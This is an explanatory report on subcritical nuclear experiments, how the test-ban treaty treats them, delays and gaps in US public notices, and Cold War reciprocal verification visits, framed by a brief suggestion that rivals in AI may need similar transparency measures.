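# Public notices and reciprocal visits for subcritical nuclear experiments, and what they suggest for AI evaluation

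## What subcritical experiments are and why outsiders cannot tell them from banned tests

In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives crush fissile material, usually plutonium, but any fission chain reaction dies away. The experiment takes place in a steel chamber underground, where instruments record how the metal behaves before it flies apart. Weapon laboratories rely on these experiments because the major nuclear powers stopped exploding warheads in the 1990s but still want to know that their stockpiles would work.

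The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT), which most states have signed but is not in force, bans nuclear explosions. Under the interpretation that the United States promotes and other nuclear-armed states largely follow, it allows subcritical experiments but bans similar ones in which the chain reaction grows for an instant and releases perhaps as much energy as a pound of TNT. Both kinds take place in sealed vessels in tunnels, with much the same equipment, and neither shakes the ground enough for the treaty's monitoring network to identify it. The United States has accused Russia and China of carrying out banned tests, and Russian officials have suspected the United States of doing the same.

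To ease these suspicions without waiting for the treaty, physicists and officials have proposed public notices, invited visits, radiation detectors beside the experiment, and later inspection of the steel chamber. Rivals in AI may eventually need similar measures, because testing what a model can do can look to outsiders much like work to make it more capable.

### Chain reactions and the multiplication factor

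When a neutron strikes a plutonium-239 nucleus, the nucleus may split. This process, called fission, releases energy and two or three neutrons. Some of those neutrons split other nuclei, while others escape the metal or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split.

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission directly causes. When k is below 1, the material is subcritical and the chain reaction dies out. At exactly 1, the material is critical and the reaction holds steady, as in a power reactor. Above 1, it is supercritical and the reaction grows exponentially.

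If a neutron sets off one fission, the expected total number of fissions, including that first one, is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) for any k below 1. The total is 5 at k = 0.8 and 20 at k = 0.95. At k = 1.05 the sum has no limit. The hundredth generation after the first fission contains about 130 fissions, and the five-hundredth contains about 39 billion. Growth stops only when the plutonium has expanded enough for neutrons to escape more easily.

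Compression matters because it packs the nuclei closer together, so that a neutron is likelier to hit one before it gets out. The value of k therefore changes from moment to moment as the explosive does its work. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, describe the change with a related quantity, α, which gives the rate at which the neutron population N grows or shrinks:

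dN/dt = α(t) N(t)

A negative α corresponds to k below 1, and a positive α to k above 1. In both kinds of experiment α climbs as the explosive squeezes the plutonium and falls as the metal rebounds. In a subcritical experiment it stays below zero throughout. In a supercritical one it rises above zero for a moment around maximum compression. The energy released, Y, is then approximately

Y = E × F₀ × ∫ exp( ∫ α dt′ ) dt

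where E is the energy of one fission and F₀ is the rate of fission that the starting neutrons set off. Because α sits inside the exponential, a modest rise in it can multiply the yield many times over. But the yield also depends on F₀, the strength of the initial burst. The energy of an experiment is therefore good evidence about whether it went supercritical, without being the same thing.

### From assembly to firing

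The United States conducts its subcritical experiments in a laboratory about 300 metres beneath the Nevada desert. The laboratory, formerly called LYNER and then U1a, is now the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that runs the warhead programme, operates it.

Scientists fit chemical explosive to a plutonium assembly designed so that k will stay below 1 even at full compression. They seal the assembly in a steel containment vessel that holds the explosion and its debris, then fire the explosive to implode the plutonium. *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2023) describes the diagnostics that the NNSA was then installing at a cost of about $2 billion. An electron accelerator 100 metres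 long drives electrons into a target outside the vessel, and the target gives off X-rays powerful enough to image the inside of the imploding metal. A burst of neutrons starts a chain reaction in the compressed plutonium, and detectors record the gamma rays from the fissions as the reaction fades.

The scientists measure how quickly the reaction fades. The physicist von Hippel (2020), in *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites*, put the highest planned value of k at about 0.95 and the time the reaction takes to die away at about 100 billionths of a second. The reaction dies more slowly the closer k comes to 1, so the scientists can work out the level of criticality from the gamma-ray record, and from that how far the plutonium compressed. They can then check whether the metal implodes as a warhead requires, without causing a nuclear explosion.

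The planned experiments would each produce about 10 billion fissions, which together release only about 0.3 joules. That is the energy of a 30-gram weight falling one metre, or of less than a tenth of a milligram of TNT. Almost all the energy released inside the vessel comes from the chemical explosive.

### Hydronuclear experiments

A hydronuclear experiment is a barely supercritical test that releases at most about as much fission energy as a few pounds of TNT. Its hardware and sequence are similar to those of a subcritical experiment, but the neutron multiplication factor k passes 1 near maximum compression, so the chain reaction grows slowly until the plutonium expands and shuts it down.

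The United States carried out such experiments between 1958 and 1961, during an earlier pause in testing. Its designers wanted to know whether certain new warheads were "one-point safe", meaning that if a bullet or an accident set off the explosive at a single point, there would be no significant nuclear yield. They removed enough plutonium to make the device certainly safe, then put it back bit by bit. At each step they detonated the explosive at what they believed to be its most sensitive point, stopping when they measured some fission yield or had established that the design was safe. According to a 2023 article by de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues, the steps were small enough to keep the fission energy below that of one pound of TNT. The Soviet Union also conducted such tests, in "Kolba" vessels built to hold a combined chemical and nuclear explosion equivalent to up to 50 kilograms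 of TNT.

One pound of TNT releases about 1.9 million joules, some six million times the fission energy of a planned American subcritical experiment. The two events would produce very different readings on a detector in the same chamber, but not on a seismometer a thousand kilometres away.

Whether a state gains much from supercritical tests is disputed. The 2023 article cites a 2012 review by the US National Academy of Sciences, which could not identify any significant advantage in tests below one ton of TNT equivalent. The article suggests that a state might conduct them to save money, because a supercritical test makes far more gamma rays and so lets a laboratory measure criticality without a $2 billion set of instruments. Paul Robinson, then director of Sandia National Laboratories, told the US Senate, in testimony quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that a country that kept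 strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection would be at "an intolerable disadvantage". The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Robinson was speaking of all tests up to the limit of detection, which is far above one ton.

### What the treaty forbids

Article I of the CTBT, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bars each party from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty deliberately leaves "nuclear explosion" undefined. In the analysis sent to Congress with the treaty in 1997, the State Department explained that the American negotiators had thought a definition unnecessary and probably problematic.

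The parties still have to assume some definition, because no one could comply with a literal ban on fission. A few nuclei in any lump of plutonium split spontaneously, even on a shelf. The United States uses the zero-yield standard, which bans any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction and allows subcritical ones. President Clinton announced the US commitment to a zero-yield treaty in August 1995. China had already argued for zero yield in the negotiations. According to the Acronym Institute, Russia had the most difficulty with the standard and accepted it after Clinton reassured Boris Yeltsin about technical assistance at two summits.

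Officials of other nuclear powers have drawn the line in different words. Von Hippel quotes three of them from a State Department collection:

- John Weston, the British ambassador to the United Nations, said in September 1995 that the treaty should permit no test explosion involving "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small".
- Serge Vinçon, a former vice president of the French Senate, said in 1998 that "cold" and subcritical tests remained possible, and described them as involving "no nuclear chain reaction".
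- Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's chief negotiator, said in 2005 that explosive experiments were permissible on condition that they were "purely chemical".

An experiment that reaches k = 0.95 under a burst of neutrons meets the American standard because its chain reaction always dies away. But it does not fit comfortably with any of these three sentences, because it does produce a short chain reaction that releases a very small amount of nuclear energy. Von Hippel does not believe that the negotiators discussed neutron-irradiated experiments. He places them between the cold subcritical tests that everyone allows and the hydronuclear tests that the treaty forbids. He adds that they let the United States learn with costly equipment what Russia or China could learn much more cheaply by going slightly supercritical.

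The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty, rejects the idea that governments read it differently. It points out that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have publicly affirmed a ban on nuclear test explosions of any yield. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) also records an understanding among the five that hydronuclear tests were banned and subcritical experiments were allowed. This is strong evidence against the claim that Russia or China openly reserved a right to small explosions. It is weaker evidence that the five share a technical definition, because a government can affirm "zero" without stating whether it means zero energy or zero growth in the chain reaction. The State Department conceded in 2019 that American efforts "did not produce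 a documented agreement" among the nuclear-weapon states on what a nuclear explosion is.

### Why there are no inspections

The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear weapons or reactors when it was negotiated, have ratified it. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists nine without a ratification in effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. Russia ratified it in 2000, but in October 2023 its parliament voted to withdraw the ratification, citing the long American failure to ratify. President Putin signed the law that November.

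Elsewhere support is close to universal. A 179th state had ratified by September 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). But the prospects for ratification among the nine are poor. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and said it was not pursuing ratification. For now, voluntary moratoria restrain the nuclear powers, as does the general rule of treaty law that a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose.

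No government can request an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, and for this subject that is the most important loss. Once the treaty is in force, any party may request one, using data from the monitoring network or from its own satellites and other lawful intelligence. The request must name an area of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, and 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's Executive Council must approve it. The organisation is practising anyway. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

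### The test sites and the accusations

Russia's counterpart to the Nevada site is Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago where the Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test, in a tunnel, in October 1990. *U.S.-Russia Test Site Transparency Measures*, by the arms control analyst Lewis, reports that Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, announced in 2012 that subcritical testing would resume there. Within months, satellites photographed a new tunnel complex and four new buildings under construction. Lewis thinks this may be a dedicated subcritical laboratory about the same size and scope as the American one, and he puts the Russian rate at around five experiments a year. China's site is Lop Nur, in the deserts of Xinjiang, where it last declared a test in 1996. Satellite images published in 2023 showed expansion at all three sites, including new tunnels and roads.

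RFE/RL's *Mushroom Clouds On the Horizon?* reports that in 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia had conducted tests that "created nuclear yield". The State Department repeated the charge in 2020 and voiced concern about secrecy at Lop Nur, China's test site. In a speech on 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of hiding them from seismic monitoring (U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). Russia and China both deny testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press, 2026).

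Russia has also been suspicious of the United States. When Russia was debating ratification, the head of its nuclear agency claimed that the United States was secretly conducting low-yield tests. More recently, Russia and others have questioned large chemical explosions in a Nevada tunnel, which the United States describes as research on detecting other countries' tests.

### The limits of seismometers and satellites

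The treaty's International Monitoring System is already operating, although the treaty is not in force. By February 2026 its operators had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities, which record ground motion, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and airborne radioactivity. The usual estimate, based on the 2012 American review, is that the network can detect an explosion of about 100 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, and smaller ones in some regions. The treaty organisation's own recent estimate is more cautious, at about 500 tonnes for identifying an event as consistent with a nuclear test (CTBTO, 2026). The two figures may differ partly because identifying an event takes a stronger signal than detecting one. The disputed experiments are far below both thresholds. For comparison, one pound of TNT is roughly one two-hundred-thousandth of 100 tons.

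Better seismometers would narrow that gap, and independent and national networks near the test sites are already more sensitive than the global one. But the ground motion they record comes from the whole explosion, and in a contained experiment the chemical explosive may release many times more energy than fission does. A sensor close enough to detect a hydronuclear test would also detect a permitted subcritical experiment, and the two records could be nearly identical. Air sampling does not help much either, because the vessel holds the radioactive debris.

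Countries can also hide larger tests by "decoupling" them, which means setting off the device inside a large cavity. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tight against the rock, which carries the shock wave outward. In a cavity, much less of the shock reaches distant sensors, an effect the NNSA (2026) compares to a stealth aircraft on radar. In January 1996, instruments in Norway picked up a magnitude 2.5 event near Novaya Zemlya, which turned out to be an undersea earthquake. According to a passage from Jones and von Hippel reproduced in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Subcritical Testing*, a signal of that size could come from a few tons of TNT in close contact with rock or from about a thousand tons in a cavity.

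The 2020 Chinese case presents the same difficulty. American officials say a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan was probably an explosion. The CTBTO found two very small events twelve seconds apart and stated that the data alone could not establish their cause. The allegation concerns a different kind of test from those in steel vessels, since DiNanno spoke of preparations for yields in the hundreds of tons. If the network's data cannot settle a question at that scale, they cannot settle one about a yield of a pound.

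Satellites can show activity at a test site, but seldom what kind. Lewis writes that the preparations for a subcritical experiment and for a low-yield nuclear test are identical. Crews bring in the same sort of vessel, cables and diagnostic equipment for both. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues speculate that the American case against Russia may rest partly on pictures of large containment vessels entering the tunnels. Such pictures would not show the value of k that the plutonium inside the vessels later reached.

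Combining satellite and seismic evidence can make a false alarm more likely. In the summer of 1997, satellites showed a lot of activity at Novaya Zemlya, including a helicopter at an airfield, and American analysts were watching for a test. That August, seismic stations recorded another earthquake, this time in the Kara Sea. It looked like a test, and Washington lodged a formal protest with Moscow. Jones and von Hippel (1997) calculated in *Transparency Measures for Subcritical Experiments Under the CTBT* that radiation measurements at the experiment itself should be adequate for verification, but only the host government can let the detectors in.

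## What the United States has announced since 1997

The United States has voluntarily acknowledged 34 subcritical experiments. Neither the CTBT nor the American moratorium on nuclear testing prohibits these experiments (Congressional Research Service, 2025). No treaty sets a deadline or a format for announcing them, so the NNSA decides when to publish a notice and what to put in it. It has announced some experiments within two days, while news of others took most of a year to come out.

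### Prompt notices and late ones

The Energy Department announced the programme in October 1995 and conducted the first experiment, Rebound, in July 1997, which gave other governments 21 months to ask what the experiments would involve. In the early years, individual experiments could also be reported quickly. Writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, Kudrik (1998) reported an American experiment of 9 December 1998 one day later and said another would follow that winter.

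The NNSA fired Pollux on 5 December 2012 and announced it just as quickly, the next day. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the agency gave the experiment's name, confirmed that it used plutonium and counted it as the 27th. An official said a new diagnostic tool had helped gather more data in this one shot than in all the earlier experiments. The previous experiment, Barolo B, was in February 2011.

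Between 2017 and 2021, news of the experiments came out much more slowly. A clock in the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum counts the days since the last nuclear test, and staff have reset it on learning of American subcritical experiments. *A-bombed city stages protests against U.S. subcritical nuclear test* (Akechi, Tanaka and Yamazaki, 2019) describes staff changing the display from 530 days to 103 on 27 May 2019, after news of an experiment on 13 February. The old reading puts the previous experiment on 13 December 2017, but the public did not learn of it until October 2018.

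The next experiment, Nightshade A, took place in November 2020 and became known in January 2021 through a document from one of the national laboratories. The exact date was not available, according to Newser's *'Peace Clock' Reset After US Nuke Test* (2021), so the museum counted from the last day of November. Two more experiments followed on 22 June and 16 September 2021, but the city learned of them only in April 2022. According to The Japan Times (2022), the clock showed 499 days by then, and the staff had to reset it to 209.

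The delays ended, at least for a time, with the first experiment in a series called Nimble. NNSA announced it on 16 May 2024, two days after conducting it (NNSA, 2024).

| Experiment | Firing date | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollux | 5 December 2012 | 6 December 2012 | 1 day |
| Vega | 13 December 2017 | October 2018 | about 10 months |
| Ediza | 13 February 2019 | May 2019 | about 3 months |
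| Nightshade A | November 2020 | January 2021 | 7 to 11 weeks |
| Nightshade B | 22 June 2021 | April 2022 | almost 10 months |
| Nightshade C | 16 September 2021 | April 2022 | almost 7 months |
| First Nimble experiment | 14 May 2024 | 16 May 2024 | 2 days |

For the five experiments from 2017 to 2021, the third column gives the month when the news reached the press or the city of Hiroshima. An obscure laboratory document may have mentioned some of them earlier, and a rival's intelligence service might have found it, but a government that wants to reassure others would not make them search for it. A change of president does not explain the pattern, because the late disclosures began under President Trump and continued under President Biden, whose administration then announced the Nimble experiment within two days.

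### How many experiments there have been

The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) gives a total of 28 experiments since 1997, the latest in August 2014. The five from 2017 to 2021 would bring that to 33, but the NNSA's total after those five was 32, five more than Pollux's number, 27. The agency therefore seems to leave out the August 2014 shot.

One possible reason is that the August 2014 shot contained no plutonium. American officials distinguish subcritical experiments from hydrodynamic ones, in which explosives compress a substitute material that cannot sustain a chain reaction. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, includes this distinction. If the shot used a substitute, the NNSA would have good reason not to count it.

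The total then rose without a new experiment. In June 2023 the NNSA's administrator, Jill Hruby, gave the total as 33 at a conference in Vienna on the test ban. Peace Depot, a research institute in Yokohama, filed a freedom-of-information request that September to find out why. The Japanese news service Nordot reported the answer the following spring. The NNSA had broadened its criteria and now counted a series of plutonium experiments called Thermos, conducted between February and May 2007, as one subcritical experiment. It had previously left them out of the count partly because they used smaller amounts of plutonium and explosive.

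So the official 33 matches the sum of the earlier figures only by coincidence. One list includes the August 2014 shot, and the other includes Thermos. The discrepancy does not suggest that anyone concealed a nuclear explosion, but a running total means little without a published list and a fixed definition. For sixteen years, the official count left out a series of explosive experiments on plutonium that the United States conducted at its former test site in 2007.

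The Nimble experiment of May 2024 brought the official total to 34. The next Nimble shot was due in the first half of 2025, according to *Third subcritical nuclear test under U.S. Biden administration conducted on May 14* (Kobayashi, 2024), but no notice of it seems to have appeared.

### The experiment planned for early 2026

Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design American warheads, was also preparing a series of five experiments. In *A critical crew*, an article in the laboratory's magazine, Gibson (2025) interviewed the staff responsible. They planned to fire the first in early 2026 in front of Cygnus, a pair of X-ray machines at PULSE. The other four would use ZEUS, a neutron source then under construction.

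Preparations for the first shot continued into the new year, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal agency that advises on safety at weapon sites, followed some of them. On 3 February Los Alamos certified a six-foot containment vessel for use in a subcritical experiment, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (2026). In the week of 30 March, the board's staff watched hazardous nuclear operations at PULSE and at the building where crews assemble the devices. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) puts the start of ZEUS in spring 2028. Neither report mentions a firing.

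The NNSA does not seem to have announced one either, so the public does not know whether the experiment took place. The agency may have postponed it, or may have conducted it and not yet disclosed it, just as it took months to disclose the 2021 experiments. The board's reports cannot rule out the second possibility, because they cover safety issues and are not a log of experiments.

Even this partial source has since become unavailable. In a July letter to Congress, DNFSB (2026) listed eight requests for access that the Energy Department had refused in six months. The NNSA had excluded the board's staff from meetings of the council that plans subcritical experiments. It had also withheld the council's schedule, which the staff had received regularly until February 2025, saying it went beyond the board's mission. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported in *DNFSB suspends publication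 of many regular reports on DOE ops* that the board then stopped posting its monthly site reports while it worked with the department on reviewing them for sensitive information. The NNSA is unlikely to give Russia or China a schedule that it withholds from an American safety board.

### One notice, sentence by sentence

The notice of 16 May 2024 has fewer than 300 words. The NNSA begins it by announcing that it carried out a subcritical experiment at PULSE on the evening of 14 May. A rival could compare this with satellite pictures of surface activity. It might also look for a weak seismic signal, although a signal would be harder to match because the NNSA did not give the hour.

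The agency then identified the experiment as the first in the Nimble series, designed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and said Los Alamos would join later. A foreign analyst could check this against American budget documents and laboratory publications. The NNSA left out the experiment's name, Nob Hill, and the number of shots in the series, though neither was secret. A Livermore official had told reporters in 2023 that Nob Hill would be the first of three, according to Defense Daily's *Livermore Fires Underground Subcritical Nuclear Experiment at Nevada Site*.

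The NNSA also stated the experiment's purpose. It wrote that it uses such experiments to support the safety, security, reliability and effectiveness of American warheads, and that this one would improve its computer models. Outsiders cannot verify what a laboratory intends to do with its data. The description is also narrower than the one Los Alamos gives. In *Answers from underground*, Gibson (2025) writes that the experiments have also helped scientists evaluate new weapon designs. A rival worried about new American warheads would learn more from that statement than from the notice.

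The NNSA's most important claim for the test ban is that the experiment "performed as predicted" and "did not form a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction". It gave no figures to support this and did not publish the prediction, so outsiders cannot compare the result with it. A laboratory that had crossed into supercriticality by accident, or had done so on purpose and wished to hide it, could publish the same words.

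The NNSA also said that "all 33 previous" experiments were consistent with the treaty's zero-yield standard. Outsiders can partly check the number, as Peace Depot did, but they cannot check compliance from the notice, which does not list the experiments.

The last paragraph quotes Marvin Adams, then the agency's head of defence programmes, who repeated a plan to conduct the experiments more often. This is one of the few statements that can be checked simply by waiting. In a later article, the operators of the Nevada site, NNSS, gave a figure of about three a year by the end of the decade. No notice has appeared since May 2024, so either the plan or the announcements are behind schedule.

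The NNSA did not state how much plutonium or explosive it used, how close the plutonium came to criticality, how many fissions occurred or which vessel held the debris. The laboratories had much of this information. The site's later article mentions more than 200 channels of data, and Gibson writes that PULSE experiments use plutonium in "weapons-relevant quantities". Scientists must also prepare a dynamic criticality safety evaluation for every experiment, which, according to DNFSB's *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026), helps to show that the device will remain subcritical under normal and abnormal conditions.

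Some of these figures could help another country understand an American warhead, which is probably why the NNSA withholds them. But it could release a less revealing figure, such as an upper limit on the number of fissions in the experiment. Outsiders could not confirm that limit from a distance either, but it would be a definite claim that a later measurement of the radiation or debris could contradict.

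### Russian and Chinese announcements

Russia has occasionally confirmed that it conducts similar experiments. On 9 December 1998, the same day as the American one, it carried out what it called a "hydrodynamic experiment" at Novaya Zemlya. Yuri Bespalko, press secretary to the Russian nuclear minister, told Bellona that the timing was a coincidence and that Russia had been performing such experiments since 1995. Officials also announced plans for more in 1999. Bespalko said the purpose was to check old weapons. He denied that Russia was improving its devices, but Kudrik considered the denial dubious.

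The Russian term "hydrodynamic" is confusing. An American weapon scientist would take it to mean that the experiment contained no plutonium. Kudrik used it to mean a subcritical experiment, which contains the ingredients of a nuclear bomb. It also sounds much like "hydronuclear", the name for the slightly supercritical tests that the treaty bans. A rival reading a one-line Russian statement could therefore place the event in any of these categories. If Russia stated whether fissile material was present and whether k stayed below 1, the meaning would be clear, though a rival could still doubt that the statement was true.

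In 2012 Rosatom announced that subcritical testing at Novaya Zemlya would resume, Lewis reported. Russia does not appear to have published a notice of any individual experiment since then. If Lewis is right that it conducts around five a year, dozens have taken place without one. Russian leaders have been more willing to talk about full nuclear tests. In November 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, called for preparations to resume them at Novaya Zemlya, and President Putin ordered officials to draw up proposals for possible preparatory work, RFE/RL reported. Putin added that Russia did not intend to violate the test ban. These warnings about possible future tests gave no information about the work already under way in Russia's tunnels.

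China publishes even less. It does not seem ever to have announced a subcritical experiment, so there is no official count, and outsiders depend on American intelligence claims. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that China might be testing by "zero-yield" methods, which the treaty would allow under the American interpretation. Williams (2026), the NNSA's administrator, repeated in testimony to Congress the more serious current charge that China has conducted hidden explosive tests. China called the accusation about 2020 "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to invent an excuse for new American tests, according to Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. That reply leaves open whether China conducts subcritical experiments.

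Russia's and China's silence hurts them both politically. "Russia's testing and China's testing, but they don't talk about it," President Trump said in October 2025 while defending his threat to resume testing. If Moscow and Beijing had issued regular notices, American officials who saw vessels and cables entering a tunnel would have had a public, lawful explanation to weigh against the claim that the two countries conduct banned tests, though the notices would not have disproved it.

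### The duty to notify under the 1974 treaty

The United States and Russia have one binding agreement that requires notice of some underground tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, bans underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. President Reagan doubted that the United States could monitor compliance, and late in his term the two governments began negotiating new verification protocols. They ratified the treaty in 1990, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, and it is in force, unlike the CTBT.

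According to RFE/RL, the State Department's compliance report of April 2025 concluded that Russia had conducted supercritical nuclear weapon tests in past years without giving the notice that the 1974 treaty requires. The charge depends on reading the treaty to require notice of very small tests as well as large ones. On that reading, even a test that releases as much fission energy as a pound of TNT requires notice, although it is far below the 150-kiloton limit. Subcritical experiments are exempt because they are not nuclear weapon tests.

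The accusation that Russia failed to give notice therefore depends on the accusation that its experiments went supercritical. Russia says it has not conducted a nuclear test since 1990, and if so, it had nothing to report. To prove that Russia should have reported a particular experiment, the United States would first need to show that the experiment went supercritical.

The treaty is still useful because, when a state has a duty to announce its tests, the absence of a notice amounts to a claim that no test took place. Evidence of a test would then expose two violations instead of one. Without that duty, the absence of a notice shows only that the state chose not to publish one. The duty does not extend to China, which is not a party to the treaty, or to the subcritical experiments that cause the confusion.

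### The chemical explosion of September 2026

A notice is more informative when the event also produces signals that outsiders can record. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA detonated chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada site to improve the detection of decoupled nuclear tests, and it published a notice the same afternoon.

Such an explosion could easily raise suspicion because it took place underground at a former nuclear test site and the NNSA added radiotracers, small amounts of radioactive material that let researchers track how gas moves away from a blast. A foreign government that detected the tremor, and perhaps a trace of radioactivity, might have wondered whether the United States had acted on President Trump's threat. The NNSA offered another explanation by naming the tunnel, mentioning the tracers, and describing the explosion as chemical and non-nuclear. It also listed the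 instruments, including seismometers, electromagnetic sensors, and samplers for gases and tracers, which are what one would expect in a study of detection.

The NNSA did not publish the time of the explosion, the amount of explosive or the size of the chamber, which made the notice harder to test. With all three, a seismologist could have identified the right signal and calculated whether its strength matched the stated amount of explosive. A signal much stronger than expected would have been evidence against the official account.

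A good match would set an upper limit on the explosion's total energy, though it would not prove that the explosion was entirely chemical. Jones and von Hippel considered this limit enough to rule out a full-scale nuclear test, in the passage that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces.

The notice's tone may have weakened its effect abroad. The NNSA repeated the accusation that China had conducted a decoupled test in June 2020, and its administrator promised that America would "never be outmatched". Chinese officials who wanted to know whether the explosion was nuclear had to find the answer in a statement that also accused their country of cheating. A short technical notice sent through diplomatic channels, with the political message published separately, would probably reassure them more.

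### How much a rival learns

Notices can reduce surprise if they come early enough. In May 2024 the NNSA told a Hiroshima newspaper, the Chugoku Shimbun, that it would conduct one experiment before the end of June. The governor of Hiroshima Prefecture had time to write to President Biden asking him to cancel it. The experiment went ahead, but nobody who had read the notice needed to see it as a sudden change in American policy. A notice published ten months afterwards, as happened with the experiment of June 2021, cannot do this. If another country had mistaken that experiment for a nuclear test, the dispute could have begun and ended before the United States publicly explained it.

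Even a late notice creates a record that others can check. Once the NNSA has named a date and a place, a satellite picture, leaked document or former employee's account that contradicts the notice becomes more damaging. In one small example, Peace Depot noticed that two official totals differed and obtained an explanation that the NNSA had not volunteered. Such checks work best in a country with a freedom-of-information law, independent newspapers and public budgets. Outsiders would have fewer documents to compare with the same notice from Russia or China.

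No number of accurate notices can show that the list is complete. A state could truthfully announce thirty subcritical experiments and omit one supercritical test. To detect the omission, inspectors would need an independent way to count experiments, such as an inventory of the vessels and tunnels. Omissions can also have less sinister causes. The NNSA left out the Thermos experiments for years because of how it defined its terms.

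A notice also cannot establish that an announced experiment was subcritical, so the dispute over very small tests has continued through decades of American announcements. Kimball (2025), in a policy paper for the Arms Control Association, urges the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to hold technical talks on ways to resolve it before the CTBT enters into force. The NNSA had already gone beyond written assurances in November 2023, when it let nongovernmental experts into the underground room where it fires the experiments and answered their questions.

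## What invited visitors to test sites have been shown

The experts who went underground in Nevada in November 2023 toured the site where the NNSA fires its experiments, but did not see one fired. A host can also invite visitors to attend a firing, or let them bring detectors and take their own measurements. The United States and the Soviet Union did both in 1988, for explosions about 300 million times as powerful as the one-pound tests now in dispute.

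### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was higher than some American officials had wanted. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations around the world readily detect explosions that large, but it was difficult to work out how large they were.

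Seismologists first measure the magnitude M of the waves from an explosion. They then find the yield q, in kilotons, from a formula:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

The United States derived the constants A and B from past explosions of known yield, using its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet test sites weakens them much less, so a Soviet explosion produced a stronger signal than an American one of the same size. The bias correction is supposed to account for this. American scientists had known of the problem since 1965, when they fired an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

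When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above it. The next year, its scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Explosions near the limit therefore kept looking like violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

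Officials also misdescribed the margin of error. They said seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, and Defense Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at twice the 150-kiloton limit, at least occasionally. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 kilotons or below, and the same chance of registering as more than 600.

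President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an American technique called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a "satellite hole" about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. A recorder on the surface measures how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave and, from that, the yield. The technique requires one country to drill beside another's bomb. It also depends on precise distances, because an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

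The Soviet Union preferred seismology to on-site measurement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, the Soviets agreed in 1987 to reconsider if the Americans could show that their method was "non-intrusive", meaning it would not reveal how the bomb was built.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try both methods on two real explosions, one at each country's test site. The American aim, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), was to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX.

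To prepare, a Soviet delegation came to Nevada in January 1988. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the delegation touring a trailer full of CORRTEX instruments and watching a cable demonstration the Americans staged. In May, the foreign ministers signed an agreement in Moscow that contained 105 pages of rules. Soviet technicians were already living at Mercury, the government settlement at the Nevada site, and by August there were 45 Soviet staff. The United States conducted six other nuclear tests during the visit and kept the Soviet staff in Mercury each time. American transport aircraft carried equipment to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where the Americans drilled a hole with their own rig.

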